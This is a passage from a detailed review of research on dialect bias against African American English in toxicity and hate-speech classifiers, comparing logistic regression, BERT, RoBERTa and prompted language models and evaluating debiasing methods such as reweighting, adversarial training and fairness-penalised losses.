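The accuracy gap is also weak evidence about wrong flags. About 97% of the AAE tweets in this dataset are labelled toxic, so almost every error on AAE is a tweet that annotators called toxic and the model did not flag. The published rates imply that BERT missed about 12% of tweets labelled toxic in AAE and 6% in SAE. Halevy and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with BERT missing 0.2% in AAE and 2.4% in SAE. The two teams must also have identified dialect differently. Kovatchev and colleagues counted 9,027 AAE tweets in the Davidson data with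 a cut-off of 0.8, while Halevy and colleagues counted 4,878 with a lower cut-off. A lower cut-off should have produced a higher count.

### Comparisons across other groups

Researchers have also compared linear and neural models across groups other than speakers of a dialect. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (2020) compares logistic regression, a CNN, a recurrent network and BERT, all trained on the same set of labelled tweets. The tweets are in five languages and come with information about their writers' age, gender, race and country. Logistic regression usually showed stronger biases than the neural networks, and the recurrent network did best overall. But the researchers found no significant correlation between how well a model detected hate speech and how fair it was.

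Other teams have compared models on Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments on news articles. Annotators marked which comments mention groups such as women, Muslims or Black people. These comparisons measure how models treat comments *about* a group, so they are only indirect evidence on dialect.

In *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, Bikkanur and Zorian (2019) compared logistic regression on TF-IDF values with an LSTM and BERT. They calculated the subgroup AUC for each identity group.

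| Model | All comments | Comments mentioning Black people | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.740 | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.734 |
| LSTM | 0.927 | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.888 |
| BERT | 0.930 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.957 |

BERT did better than the other models for every group, but logistic regression treated the groups more evenly. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.115 for BERT and 0.077 for logistic regression. The overall AUC for logistic regression is suspiciously low for a model trained on 1.6 million comments, possibly because it was calculated from yes-or-no decisions instead of probabilities, which would usually lower it.

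Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, compared 16 neural models trained on the same 310,000 comments. They measured how well each model ranked harmless comments about a group below toxic comments that didn't mention it, and combined the results across groups. The nine versions of BERT and its relatives scored between 0.874 and 0.901. Two recurrent networks scored 0.862 and 0.876, and two CNNs scored 0.788 and 0.849. The CNNs were also less accurate overall, so the type of network affected both accuracy and how the models treated identity groups.

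*Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (Kumar and Kumar, 2021) found a smaller difference between recurrent and convolutional networks. With the same embeddings, the largest LSTM had a subgroup AUC of 0.873 for comments mentioning Black people, and the largest CNN had 0.845. For comments mentioning gay people, both scored about 0.863. The paper reports that more accurate models were generally less biased, but its measure of bias includes overall AUC, so some of this correlation comes from the measure itself.

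None of these studies tested a recent large language model against logistic regression on AAE. Their results are about BERT, earlier networks, and networks that came soon after it.

### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data can differ in fairness. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 pretrained language models, with 12 million to 400 million parameters, on Civil Comments and on HateXplain, a smaller collection of posts from Twitter and Gab. They repeated the training with different random seeds.

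Their measure of unfairness compares posts that mention a topic, such as religion, with posts that don't. The score is the larger of two differences between these groups, one in the false positive rate and the other in the share of toxic posts found. A score of 0 means that each rate is the same for both groups.

On HateXplain, several models' scores varied by 0.15 or more depending on the seed. The score of DeBERTa-large, one of the largest models, ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, which placed it among the best or the worst models in the study depending on the seed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless posts, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. On Civil Comments, scores varied by up to about 0.05.

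Larger models were slightly fairer on average. The correlation between size and unfairness was −0.36 on Civil Comments and −0.19 on HateXplain, so in a linear model size would account for only about 13% of the variation in unfairness on the first dataset and 4% on the second.

On Civil Comments, fairness generally kept improving with more training data after accuracy had levelled off, so a developer who stopped collecting posts then could miss further gains. On HateXplain, fairness went up and down as the researchers added data.

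These results concern topics, but the same problem can arise with dialect. In Halevy and colleagues' experiment on the Davidson data, BERT's false positive rate had a standard deviation across seeds of 11.5 percentage points for AAE and 1.2 points for SAE, while its accuracy varied by only 0.2 points. Much of the variation in the AAE rate comes from having only 13 harmless AAE tweets, since a single tweet changes the rate by almost eight points.

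This makes it harder for an outside researcher to estimate a platform's disparity with a simple model. Even a researcher who knew the platform's training data and the exact design of its network would not know which of the possible training runs the platform had deployed. Logistic regression has a single best set of weights, so repeating its training would not show how much the network's disparity might vary. A small difference between one run of BERT and one logistic regression is also weak evidence about the two types of model.

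### Reweighting the training tweets

A developer can also keep the same type of model and the labels but change what training minimises. This tests reading (c), that no reasonable method will remove the disparity as long as the data stay the same.

Mozafari and colleagues reweighted the training tweets so that, as far as possible, no two-word phrase strongly predicted a class. They gave each tweet an extra weight, α, and multiplied its contribution to the loss by 1 + α. Suppose ten tweets contain a phrase and annotators labelled eight of them sexist. If the other two each count four times, they have the same total weight as the eight, and the phrase no longer predicts either class.

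Reweighting reduced all four of BERT's ratios. With the Davidson data, the ratio for hate speech fell from 2.2 to 1.4 and the ratio for offensive language from 2.5 to 1.8. With the Waseem data, the ratio for racism fell from 10.6 to 3.7 and the ratio for sexism from 2.9 to 2.6.

However, the fall in the ratio for sexism is misleading. BERT's average probability of sexism rose from 5.5% to 9.2% for white-aligned tweets, and the published ratio implies a rise from 16.2% to about 23.6% for black-aligned tweets. The gap therefore widened from 11 to about 14 percentage points. People in both groups would probably have had more tweets flagged.

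Reweighting also lowered F1 from 91 to 86 on the Davidson data and from 81 to 78 on the Waseem data. Part of this drop may not reflect worse abuse detection, because the test tweets have the same links between phrases and labels as the training tweets.

### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training to try to remove information about dialect from inside the model. An encoder, here a recurrent network, turns each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses those numbers to predict abuse, and an adversary uses them to predict whether the tweet is in AAE.

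Training alternates between two steps. The adversary first learns to recognise the dialect from the encoder's output. The encoder and classifier then change to minimise

α × *L*(abuse prediction, label) + (1 − α) × *L*(dialect prediction, 0.5)

where *L* is the usual loss for a prediction. The second term is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% probability of being AAE, in other words when it can only guess. The researchers set α to 0.05, so most of the weight was on hiding the dialect.

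With the Founta data, this reduced the share of harmless AAE tweets that the model wrongly called abusive from 20.9% to 17.7%. Among 20,000 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' AAE collection, which the team assumed to be harmless, the share flagged fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. Accuracy fell by about one point, while macro F1 rose slightly.

With the Davidson data, the method raised the false positive rate for AAE from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets toxic, which left only 49 on which the rate could improve. But the model also flagged slightly more of the 20,000 Blodgett tweets (24.3% instead of 23.7%), which a small test set can't explain. A more likely reason is that the training data contained too few harmless AAE tweets for the model to learn what they look like.

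The team reported false positive rates only for AAE, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap with SAE narrowed. The training also didn't completely hide the dialect from the adversary, whose accuracy fell by about 6 to 10 points on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other. With longer training, the model became much worse at detecting abuse.

In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) applied the same method to RoBERTa, using the Founta data. They also tried a variant that trains all the parts at once and reverses the adversary's effect on the encoder. In the first experiment, they trained on equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets but kept the original labels, so a larger share of the AAE tweets was labeled abusive. Neither method had much effect on the disparity, even though the adversary's accuracy fell from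 83% to less than 35% in most runs.

That fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the dialect information was gone. If most test tweets are white-aligned, an adversary that labeled every tweet AAE would also have very low accuracy, whatever information the encoder kept.

Iftimie and Zinn then removed some white-aligned tweets so that each label was equally common in both dialects. RoBERTa without an adversary still showed about the same disparity as before. Adding an adversary reduced the disparity, but partly because the model wrongly flagged more white-aligned tweets. The improvement also disappeared when they merged the four classes into two.

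So balancing the labels was not enough by itself, and hiding the dialect worked only when the labels were also balanced. *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze, 2022) reports a similar result with BERT-based models. Balancing the training data made the models fairer with respect to gender but not race.

### Adding fairness to the loss

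Kovatchev and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises a difference between the dialects:

(*L*_AAE − *L*_SAE)²

Each *L* is the usual loss, corrected for unequal class sizes. A developer chooses how much this term counts compared with overall accuracy.

The method almost eliminated the accuracy gap in all three networks. BERT's gap fell from 6.1 points to 0.1, and its overall accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. The CNN and the BiLSTM lost two to three points of accuracy. BERT's false positive rate for AAE fell from 13.3% to 8.8%, while its rate for SAE rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

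This is the strongest result against reading (c), because the data and the model stayed the same and the false positive gap fell from 8.6 points to 1.5. But a model can be equally accurate for both groups and still treat them differently when most AAE tweets have a toxic label. The published rates imply that BERT's flag ratio rose from about 1.19 to about 1.26. With the fairness term, the model made fewer mistakes on harmless AAE tweets, but it also flagged more of the AAE tweets that annotators had labeled toxic, which are far more numerous. If many of these labels are wrong, the fairness term made the model repeat more of the annotators' mistakes.

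Halevy and colleagues tested another method of this kind, MinDiff, which penalises differences between the scores that a model gives to the two dialects. It often failed to train properly. On the combined toxic data, BERT's average F1 dropped from 0.890 to 0.227, with large differences between seeds. The experiment therefore shows little about whether MinDiff could reduce bias in a model that still worked.

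They had more success with explanation regularisation, which discourages a model from relying too much on particular words without regard to context. They applied it to terms such as the "-a" form of the n-word. On the Davidson data, one version reduced BERT's false positive rate from 30.8% to 24.6% for AAE and from 10.8% to 7.7% for SAE. The drop for AAE amounts to less than one tweet on average, and the flag ratio rose slightly, from 1.23 to 1.25.

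### A second classifier for AAE

Halevy and colleagues' own proposal adds a specialised classifier. An ordinary BERT model first classifies every tweet. If it flags a tweet that the dialect model identifies as AAE, a second BERT model determines the final label. The researchers pretrained this second model further on unlabelled AAE tweets, then fine-tuned it only on labelled AAE tweets. Because the extra pretraining uses text from outside the labelled data, the system changes more than the method.

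The second model receives only AAE tweets that the first has flagged, so it can remove flags from AAE tweets but never add any. This almost guarantees a lower AAE flag rate, however well or badly the second model handles the dialect. The reduction therefore doesn't show whether the model removes the right flags, which is what matters.

The table brings together the measured effects of these methods. Each cell gives the value before and after the change.

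| Study | Method | Training data | Measure | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozafari and colleagues | reweighting | Davidson | average probability of "offensive" | 36% → 19.3% | 14.3% → 10.6% |
| Mozafari and colleagues | reweighting | Waseem | average probability of "sexism" | 16.2% → about 23.6% | 5.5% → 9.2% |
| Xia and colleagues | adversary | Founta | false positive rate, abusive | 20.9% → 17.7% | not reported |
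| Xia and colleagues | adversary | Davidson | false positive rate, offensive | 38.3% → 42.6% | not reported |
| Kovatchev and colleagues | fairness term | Davidson | false positive rate | 13.3% → 8.8% | 4.6% → 7.3% |
| Halevy and colleagues | MinDiff | Davidson | false positive rate | 30.8% → 74.6% | 10.8% → 60.1% |
| Halevy and colleagues | explanation regularisation | Davidson | false positive rate | 30.8% → 24.6% | 10.8% → 7.7% |
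| Halevy and colleagues | second classifier | Davidson | false positive rate | 30.8% → 26.2% | 10.8% → 12.1% |
| Halevy and colleagues | second classifier | combined, toxic | false positive rate | 30.0% → 27.7% | 4.6% → 5.2% |

Several methods reduced wrong flags on AAE, but only Kovatchev and colleagues' fairness term brought the two false positive rates close together. For hate speech, the second classifier overcorrected, reducing the flag ratio from 1.23 to 0.45, so the system flagged AAE less than half as often as SAE. It also missed about 80% of the AAE tweets labelled hateful, compared with 52% for ordinary BERT.

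A developer can also leave the trained model alone and adjust its outputs. Baldini and colleagues tried a method that changes a model's scores to make its error rates more equal across groups. For BERT on Civil Comments, unfairness between comments that mention religion and comments that don't fell from 0.18 to 0.08. For race, unfairness fell only from 0.10 to 0.09. The method is quick and takes little compute, but it needs labels for both toxicity and group.

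Efforts to reduce bias against one kind of group may not help speakers of AAE. Resende and colleagues found that models described as "unbiased" were still biased against texts with AAE expressions.

Wrong labels make all these methods hard to judge. Halevy and colleagues read the 17 AAE tweets that their system had misclassified in one test run, and concluded that the annotators had mislabelled six of them. Annotators had labelled five of the six toxic, but the researchers considered them harmless, such as "yall trash but cold", so the system's failure to flag them counted as an error. Six tweets are too few to estimate how often this happens.

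## What pretraining brings in from outside the labelled data

BERT and the other pretrained models in these experiments contain information that isn't in the labelled tweets. This may be why BERT linked the "-a" form of the n-word with racism, as Mozafari and colleagues suspected. Researchers can test for such effects by adding or removing pretraining while keeping the labelled posts the same.

### How a word that no annotator labelled gets a score

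Unlike a bag-of-words model, a classifier built on pretrained embeddings can score a word that is missing from the training posts, because its weights apply to the numbers that represent words and not to the words themselves.

Suppose each word has just two numbers, *v*₁ and *v*₂ (real embeddings often have hundreds), and training on the labelled posts gives this score for a one-word post:

*z* = −1 + 4*v*₁ − 3*v*₂

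The numbers in the table are invented.

| Word | In the labelled posts | *v*₁, *v*₂ | Score | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | yes | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| friend | yes | 0.1, 0.9 | −3.3 | 0.04 |
| moron | no | 0.8, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| finna | no | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

"Moron" gets a high score because people use it in similar contexts to "idiot", so pretraining gives the two words similar numbers. This helps the model recognise an insult that no annotator labelled. But if "finna" often appears near insults in the general text, the same mechanism gives it a probability of 0.55, which is high enough to be flagged at a threshold of 0.5. A bag-of-words model with the same intercept would give both words 0.27. Relabelling posts that contain "finna" can't fix the error, because the labelled data has none.

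### Word embeddings and gender

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber avoided embeddings because earlier studies had found social biases in them. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) measured how embeddings affect an abuse classifier's treatment of men and women. They trained three neural networks on sexist and harmless tweets from the two Waseem datasets, and then on about 60,000 tweets from the Founta dataset. Each network started with random numbers for every word, word2vec embeddings computed from Google News, or FastText embeddings computed from Wikipedia.

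The test used 576 pairs of template sentences that differed only in gender, such as "He is happy" and "She is happy". The table gives the difference in false positive rate between the male and female sentences, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. A GRU is a type of recurrent network, and attention lets it give some words more influence than others.

| Training data | Network | Random start | word2vec | FastText |
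|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem, sexism | CNN | 24.9 | 26.3 | 32.7 |
| Waseem, sexism | GRU | 13.6 | 25.4 | 28.4 |
| Waseem, sexism | GRU with attention | 21.9 | 30.6 | 36.5 |
| Founta, abusive or hateful | CNN | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Founta, abusive or hateful | GRU | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Founta, abusive or hateful | GRU with attention | 3.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

With the Waseem tweets, embeddings widened the gap against sentences about women in every network. With the Founta tweets, all the gaps were small, and embeddings narrowed them in two of the three networks. The effect of embeddings on bias therefore varies, possibly because they spread an association that the labels already contain. If annotators labelled many tweets containing "women" as sexist, a network with embeddings can extend that association to "girl" or "she".

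The random-start networks are a weak comparison, though. After training on the Waseem tweets, they could barely rank offensive template sentences above harmless ones, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.59. Pretrained embeddings raised the AUCs to between 0.62 and 0.66. Some of the smaller gaps may reflect how little the random-start networks had learned.

Park and colleagues also found that, even in networks using pretrained embeddings, changing the labelled data was a better way to reduce the bias than cleaning the embeddings. Replacing word2vec with a version that other researchers had stripped of gender stereotypes made the gap on the Waseem data slightly wider in all three networks. Adding copies of the training tweets with male and female words swapped reduced the GRU's gap from 25.4 to 4.0 points and the CNN's from 26.3 to 10.4.

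### RoBERTa with and without pretraining

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used RoBERTa to test more directly whether stereotypes in a pretrained model survive fine-tuning and cause errors in a toxicity classifier.

They first measured the stereotypes. For each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", they gave RoBERTa sentences with a blank where a description of the person should go, collected the 20 words it considered most likely, and used another model to score how negative those words were. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on just under 130,000 labelled Wikipedia comments from Dixon and colleagues' study, and measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless text that mentioned each term. (The formula printed in the paper describes missed toxic comments, but the text and tables refer to false positives, so the formula is probably a mistake.)

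They repeated this after changing either the model or the data. Before fine-tuning, they either added random noise to RoBERTa's word embeddings or replaced all its weights with random ones, which removes the pretraining completely. In other versions, they left the model alone and removed comments containing the identity terms from the fine-tuning data.

A regression across the pretrained versions compared the two possible sources of bias. The false positive rate was 6.3% higher when the toxic share of a term's mentions in the labelled comments was ten percentage points higher, and 3.7% higher when the pretrained model's descriptions were one standard deviation more negative. These are relative increases, so a 6.3% rise would take a false positive rate of 10% to about 10.6%.

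The comparison depends on the units, because a change of ten percentage points is not equivalent to a change of one standard deviation. The 3.7% figure also includes versions with added noise, which may have weakened the link between the original stereotypes and the final errors. The gap is much smaller for unmodified RoBERTa, where the published coefficients imply increases of about 6.5% for the labelled data and 5.9% for the stereotypes.

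Other results point more clearly to the labelled data as the source of bias. For unmodified RoBERTa, the stereotypes alone explained about 7% of the variation in false positives, and adding the measures of the labelled data raised this to about 30%. So the labelled data accounted for most of the variation the regression explained, but about 70% remained unexplained.

Pretraining plays a larger role in the experiment with removed comments. The table shows how closely each version's pattern of bias across the 50 terms matched that of ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa.

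| Labelled comments | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| all kept | 1 | 0.64 |
| toxic comments with identity terms removed | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| all comments with identity terms removed | 0.93 | 0.09 |

The first row supports the view that bias comes from the labelled data. A model without pretraining learned much the same pattern from the comments alone, and its largest biases, such as the one against "gay", were at least as large as the pretrained model's.

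The last row shows how fixing the data can fail. Removing every comment with an identity term broke the pattern in the model without pretraining, as it would in a bag-of-words model, but hardly changed it in the pretrained model. Steed and colleagues found that their model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. They suggest that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult, and kept this association even when the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

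Testing a data repair on logistic regression may therefore mislead a developer about whether it will work on a pretrained model. This may be partly because removing comments gives the pretrained model no evidence against what it has already learned, whereas the swapped tweets in the gender experiment did. But balancing the data can also fail. In a second task, Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from online biographies. Giving each occupation equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies barely changed the pattern of gender bias (correlation of 0.94).

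More thorough editing may work better. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated both tasks with BERT and got similar results. In the biographies, they also removed the 75 words whose embeddings were closest to pronouns such as "he" and "she", which reduced the bias even in the pretrained model. They claim in the abstract that even slight changes to the fine-tuning data have a significant effect after pretraining, but their own results on identity terms contradict this.

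The model without pretraining was only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for pretrained RoBERTa, so its errors could be partly random. But the same weak type of model had a correlation of 0.64 before the comments were removed, so removing them probably did break the pattern.

Neither team tested dialect, and Steed and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to bias against AAE. Dialect would also be harder to remove than 50 identity terms, which a researcher can search for. AAE includes spelling and grammar as well as vocabulary, and a pretrained model may recognise it from features that no word list covers.

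### Dialect prejudice in language models

Pretrained models associate AAE with negative stereotypes. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and three colleagues gave language models short sentences in AAE and in standard English and asked them to describe the speaker. According to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, all the models produced overwhelmingly negative stereotypes about AAE speakers. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* reports that the descriptions included "dirty", "stupid" and "lazy".

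RoBERTa was one of the models Hofmann and colleagues tested. Iftimie and Zinn, and later Zhou and colleagues, had fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect abuse, so some of the disparity they measured may have come from associations it had learned before fine-tuning. But Hofmann and colleagues did not fine-tune the models for moderation, so their experiment can't show how much of the prejudice would affect what a classifier flags.

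The stereotypes may matter more when a platform uses a language model to moderate from written instructions, without fine-tuning it on labelled posts. There is then no annotated task dataset that could have caused the bias or that could be corrected to reduce it.

### Disparity in models that moderate from a prompt

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a speaker's dialect changes such a model's decisions. They had the language model Llama-3-8B rewrite 3,000 sentences from a hate speech dataset in five dialects, including African American English. For comparison, they also put "The African-American person said" in front of the original sentences. The table shows how often each change reversed the model's decision about whether a sentence was hateful.

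| Model | Ethnicity stated | Rewritten in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.3% | 8.5% |

In every model except the smallest, dialect reversed more decisions than a stated ethnicity did. But in most models, many of these reversals were from "hateful" to "not hateful". British dialect also reversed 10.5% of GPT-4-turbo's decisions, more than African American English (AAE) did. The total number of reversals therefore measures how unstable the model is, not how biased it is against AAE. Sentences first judged harmless were more likely to become "hateful" in African American or Jamaican dialect than in the other three, and this is the evidence of bias.

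The rewritten sentences are also a weak substitute for real AAE. In one, a plain remark about a procedure becomes a string of clichés such as "fo sho" and "ya hear me". Caricature or changes in meaning may have caused some of the reversals.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, made a more careful comparison with 19 models, queried between January and March 2026. Each model labelled 20 pairs of messages with the same content, one in SAE and one with documented features of AAE grammar such as the habitual "be". Eighteen of the 19 models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often. The average gap was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 labelled the AAE versions as expressing anger more often, by an average of 15.3 points.

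Because the paired messages have the same content, a real difference in abuse can't easily explain the gap, though it could in the 2019 audit. The dialect model used to find AAE tweets can't explain it either. But the sample of messages is small, and querying each model 50 times, as Törnberg did, doesn't enlarge it. The messages were also written for the experiment. Google's models gave no usable answer about a fifth to a quarter of the time, mainly because they refused to judge negative traits, and the analysis leaves those cases out. The result is good evidence that the bias is widespread in these models, but it can't be used to estimate how many real AAE posts a platform would wrongly flag.

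Safety filters for image generators, which check the user's text before or during image generation, provide a more direct measure of wrong flags. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that one filter, PromptGuard, blocked 43.6% of harmless requests in AAE, 23.4 percentage points more than in SAE. Another, SLD, blocked only 0.6%, slightly less than in SAE. Without a filter, the image generators treated the dialects much more alike, so most of the disparity came from the safety measures. SLD's result shows that a large disparity isn't inevitable, although image requests differ from social media posts.

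### Different systems, different decisions

A platform's choice of system can also determine which posts it removes. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran seven systems on 958,500 artificial hateful sentences. Each sentence combined one of 125 groups with a hateful phrase, and most also included a call for exclusion or harm. The average score ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for a moderation tool from Mistral.

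Scores from different systems aren't directly comparable, because each developer sets its own scale and threshold. Mistral's tool appeared to flag anything above 0.629, and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40. Of the two, only OpenAI's tool would therefore flag a score of 0.5.

Harmless sentences without slurs usually got low scores. The systems disagreed much more about positive sentences that contained a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142.

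Fasching and Lelkes varied the group a sentence was about, not the speaker's dialect. But a system that treats a slur as hateful in any context seems likely to flag friendly uses of reclaimed slurs too. Their results also make it harder to estimate one system's disparity from another's, because two systems can apply opposite rules to the same words.

The cause of such disagreements is uncertain. Developers use different training text, safety training and filters around the model. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, conclude that safety training alone does not explain how models differ, and point instead to censorship in the deployed systems.

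### What counts as training data

In the 2019 audit, "training data" meant labelled tweets. A language model that moderates from a prompt has at least two other kinds. Developers first train it to predict words in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. They then usually collect preference ratings, in which people or other models choose the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

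Both web text and human preference ratings could carry dialect bias. Web text contains stereotypes about people who speak African American English (AAE). It can also contain too little ordinary AAE, especially if a developer filters it with a toxicity classifier that wrongly flags the dialect. Raters may prefer answers in standard English, and a reward model trained on their ratings can learn to apply that preference consistently. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study of biases against African American language in reward models.

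Törnberg attributes the dialect gaps to the low status of AAE in the text used for training. Models from nine organisations gave similar results, which is consistent with this because those organisations probably use much of the same web text. But the experiment did not change any training data, so it can't separate the effect of web text from that of preference ratings.

Another of its results suggests that later training can change one racial bias and leave another in place. All 19 models rated people with names associated with Black Americans as slightly more hireable than people with white-associated names, by an average of 3.1 points, but rated writers of AAE as less hireable, by an average of 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected, and overcorrected, the bias that auditors can most easily detect. If so, name bias and dialect bias need separate tests.

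If "training data" includes all this text and these ratings, the audit's claim about the source of bias is hard to dispute, because a language model starts with random weights and learns nearly everything from data. But the claim is also less useful, because a platform that could relabel 25,000 tweets can't relabel the web, and it may not know what text or ratings the developer used. If "training data" means only the labelled posts, as it did in 2019, the claim can't explain bias in a model that uses no labelled posts for the task.

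The two kinds of data are also becoming harder to separate, because researchers now use language models as annotators. Suppose a model labels AAE posts toxic nine points more often than SAE posts with the same meaning. A logistic regression trained on those labels would tend to learn the difference, although it has no pretraining. An auditor who looked only at the logistic regression would find a fault in its labelled data, though the fault began in the language model. Törnberg warns that the usual check, comparing a small sample of the model's labels with human ones, is unlikely to reveal such effects.

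### Whether context about the speaker helps

Better training data may not be enough for reclaimed slurs, whose meaning can depend on who is speaking. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2021 test of two fine-tuned transformers and two commercial services. The four systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless sentences with ordinary swearing. The paper suggests that models have learned that swearing can be harmless because they have seen many examples of it, but have seen few examples of slurs used harmlessly.

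A model that receives information about the speaker could, in principle, tell a friendly use of a slur from a hostile one. Davidson (2025) tested this in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, a follow-up to the 2019 audit that used models that process images as well as text. Each model received a hate speech policy and simulated social media posts, which varied in the slurs used, the user's apparent identity and other details. Davidson compared the models' decisions with those of 1,854 people.

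Larger, more advanced models took context into account and came close to human judgement. An earlier paper from the same project, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that GPT-4o recognised norms about when members of marginalised groups can use reclaimed slurs. A bag-of-words model can't recognise these norms.

Many models, especially smaller ones, still showed biases related to users' demographics and to particular words. Prompting could make a model more sensitive to context but could not make it ignore context. A platform that wanted to judge every user's words alike therefore could not rely on telling the model to disregard identity. Agreement with people is also an imperfect standard, since they may share the biases of the annotators who labelled the older datasets.

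Other studies suggest that naming a dialect can make a model more biased. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models associated AAE tweets with more negative traits than SAE tweets, and that stating the dialect made this worse for some traits. The broadcaster DW reported on another study, in which models described dialect speakers as uneducated and in need of anger management. The bias grew when the researchers told the models that the text was in dialect.

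By contrast, the human annotators in Sap and colleagues' experiment became more lenient when they knew the dialect. But they had also read that certain words are considered harmless in AAE, and Davidson's models had a policy to apply. A dialect label alone gives a model no such guidance, so it may bring out the stereotypes the model has already learned. Describing a speaker's character is also a different task from deciding whether a post breaks a rule.

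It is still uncertain how many false positives speaker context would prevent on a real platform, because Davidson's posts were simulated and the studies that named the dialect measured traits rather than whether posts were flagged. A platform that guessed users' identities from their profile pictures could also wrongly excuse a white user who directed a slur at a Black user, or penalise a Black user whose picture showed something else.

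A simpler remedy is to require a higher score before flagging any post in AAE. This would reduce false positives, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* points out that making a system less sensitive to a dialect also reduces protection for its speakers. The system would be more likely to miss a post in AAE that harasses another AAE speaker.
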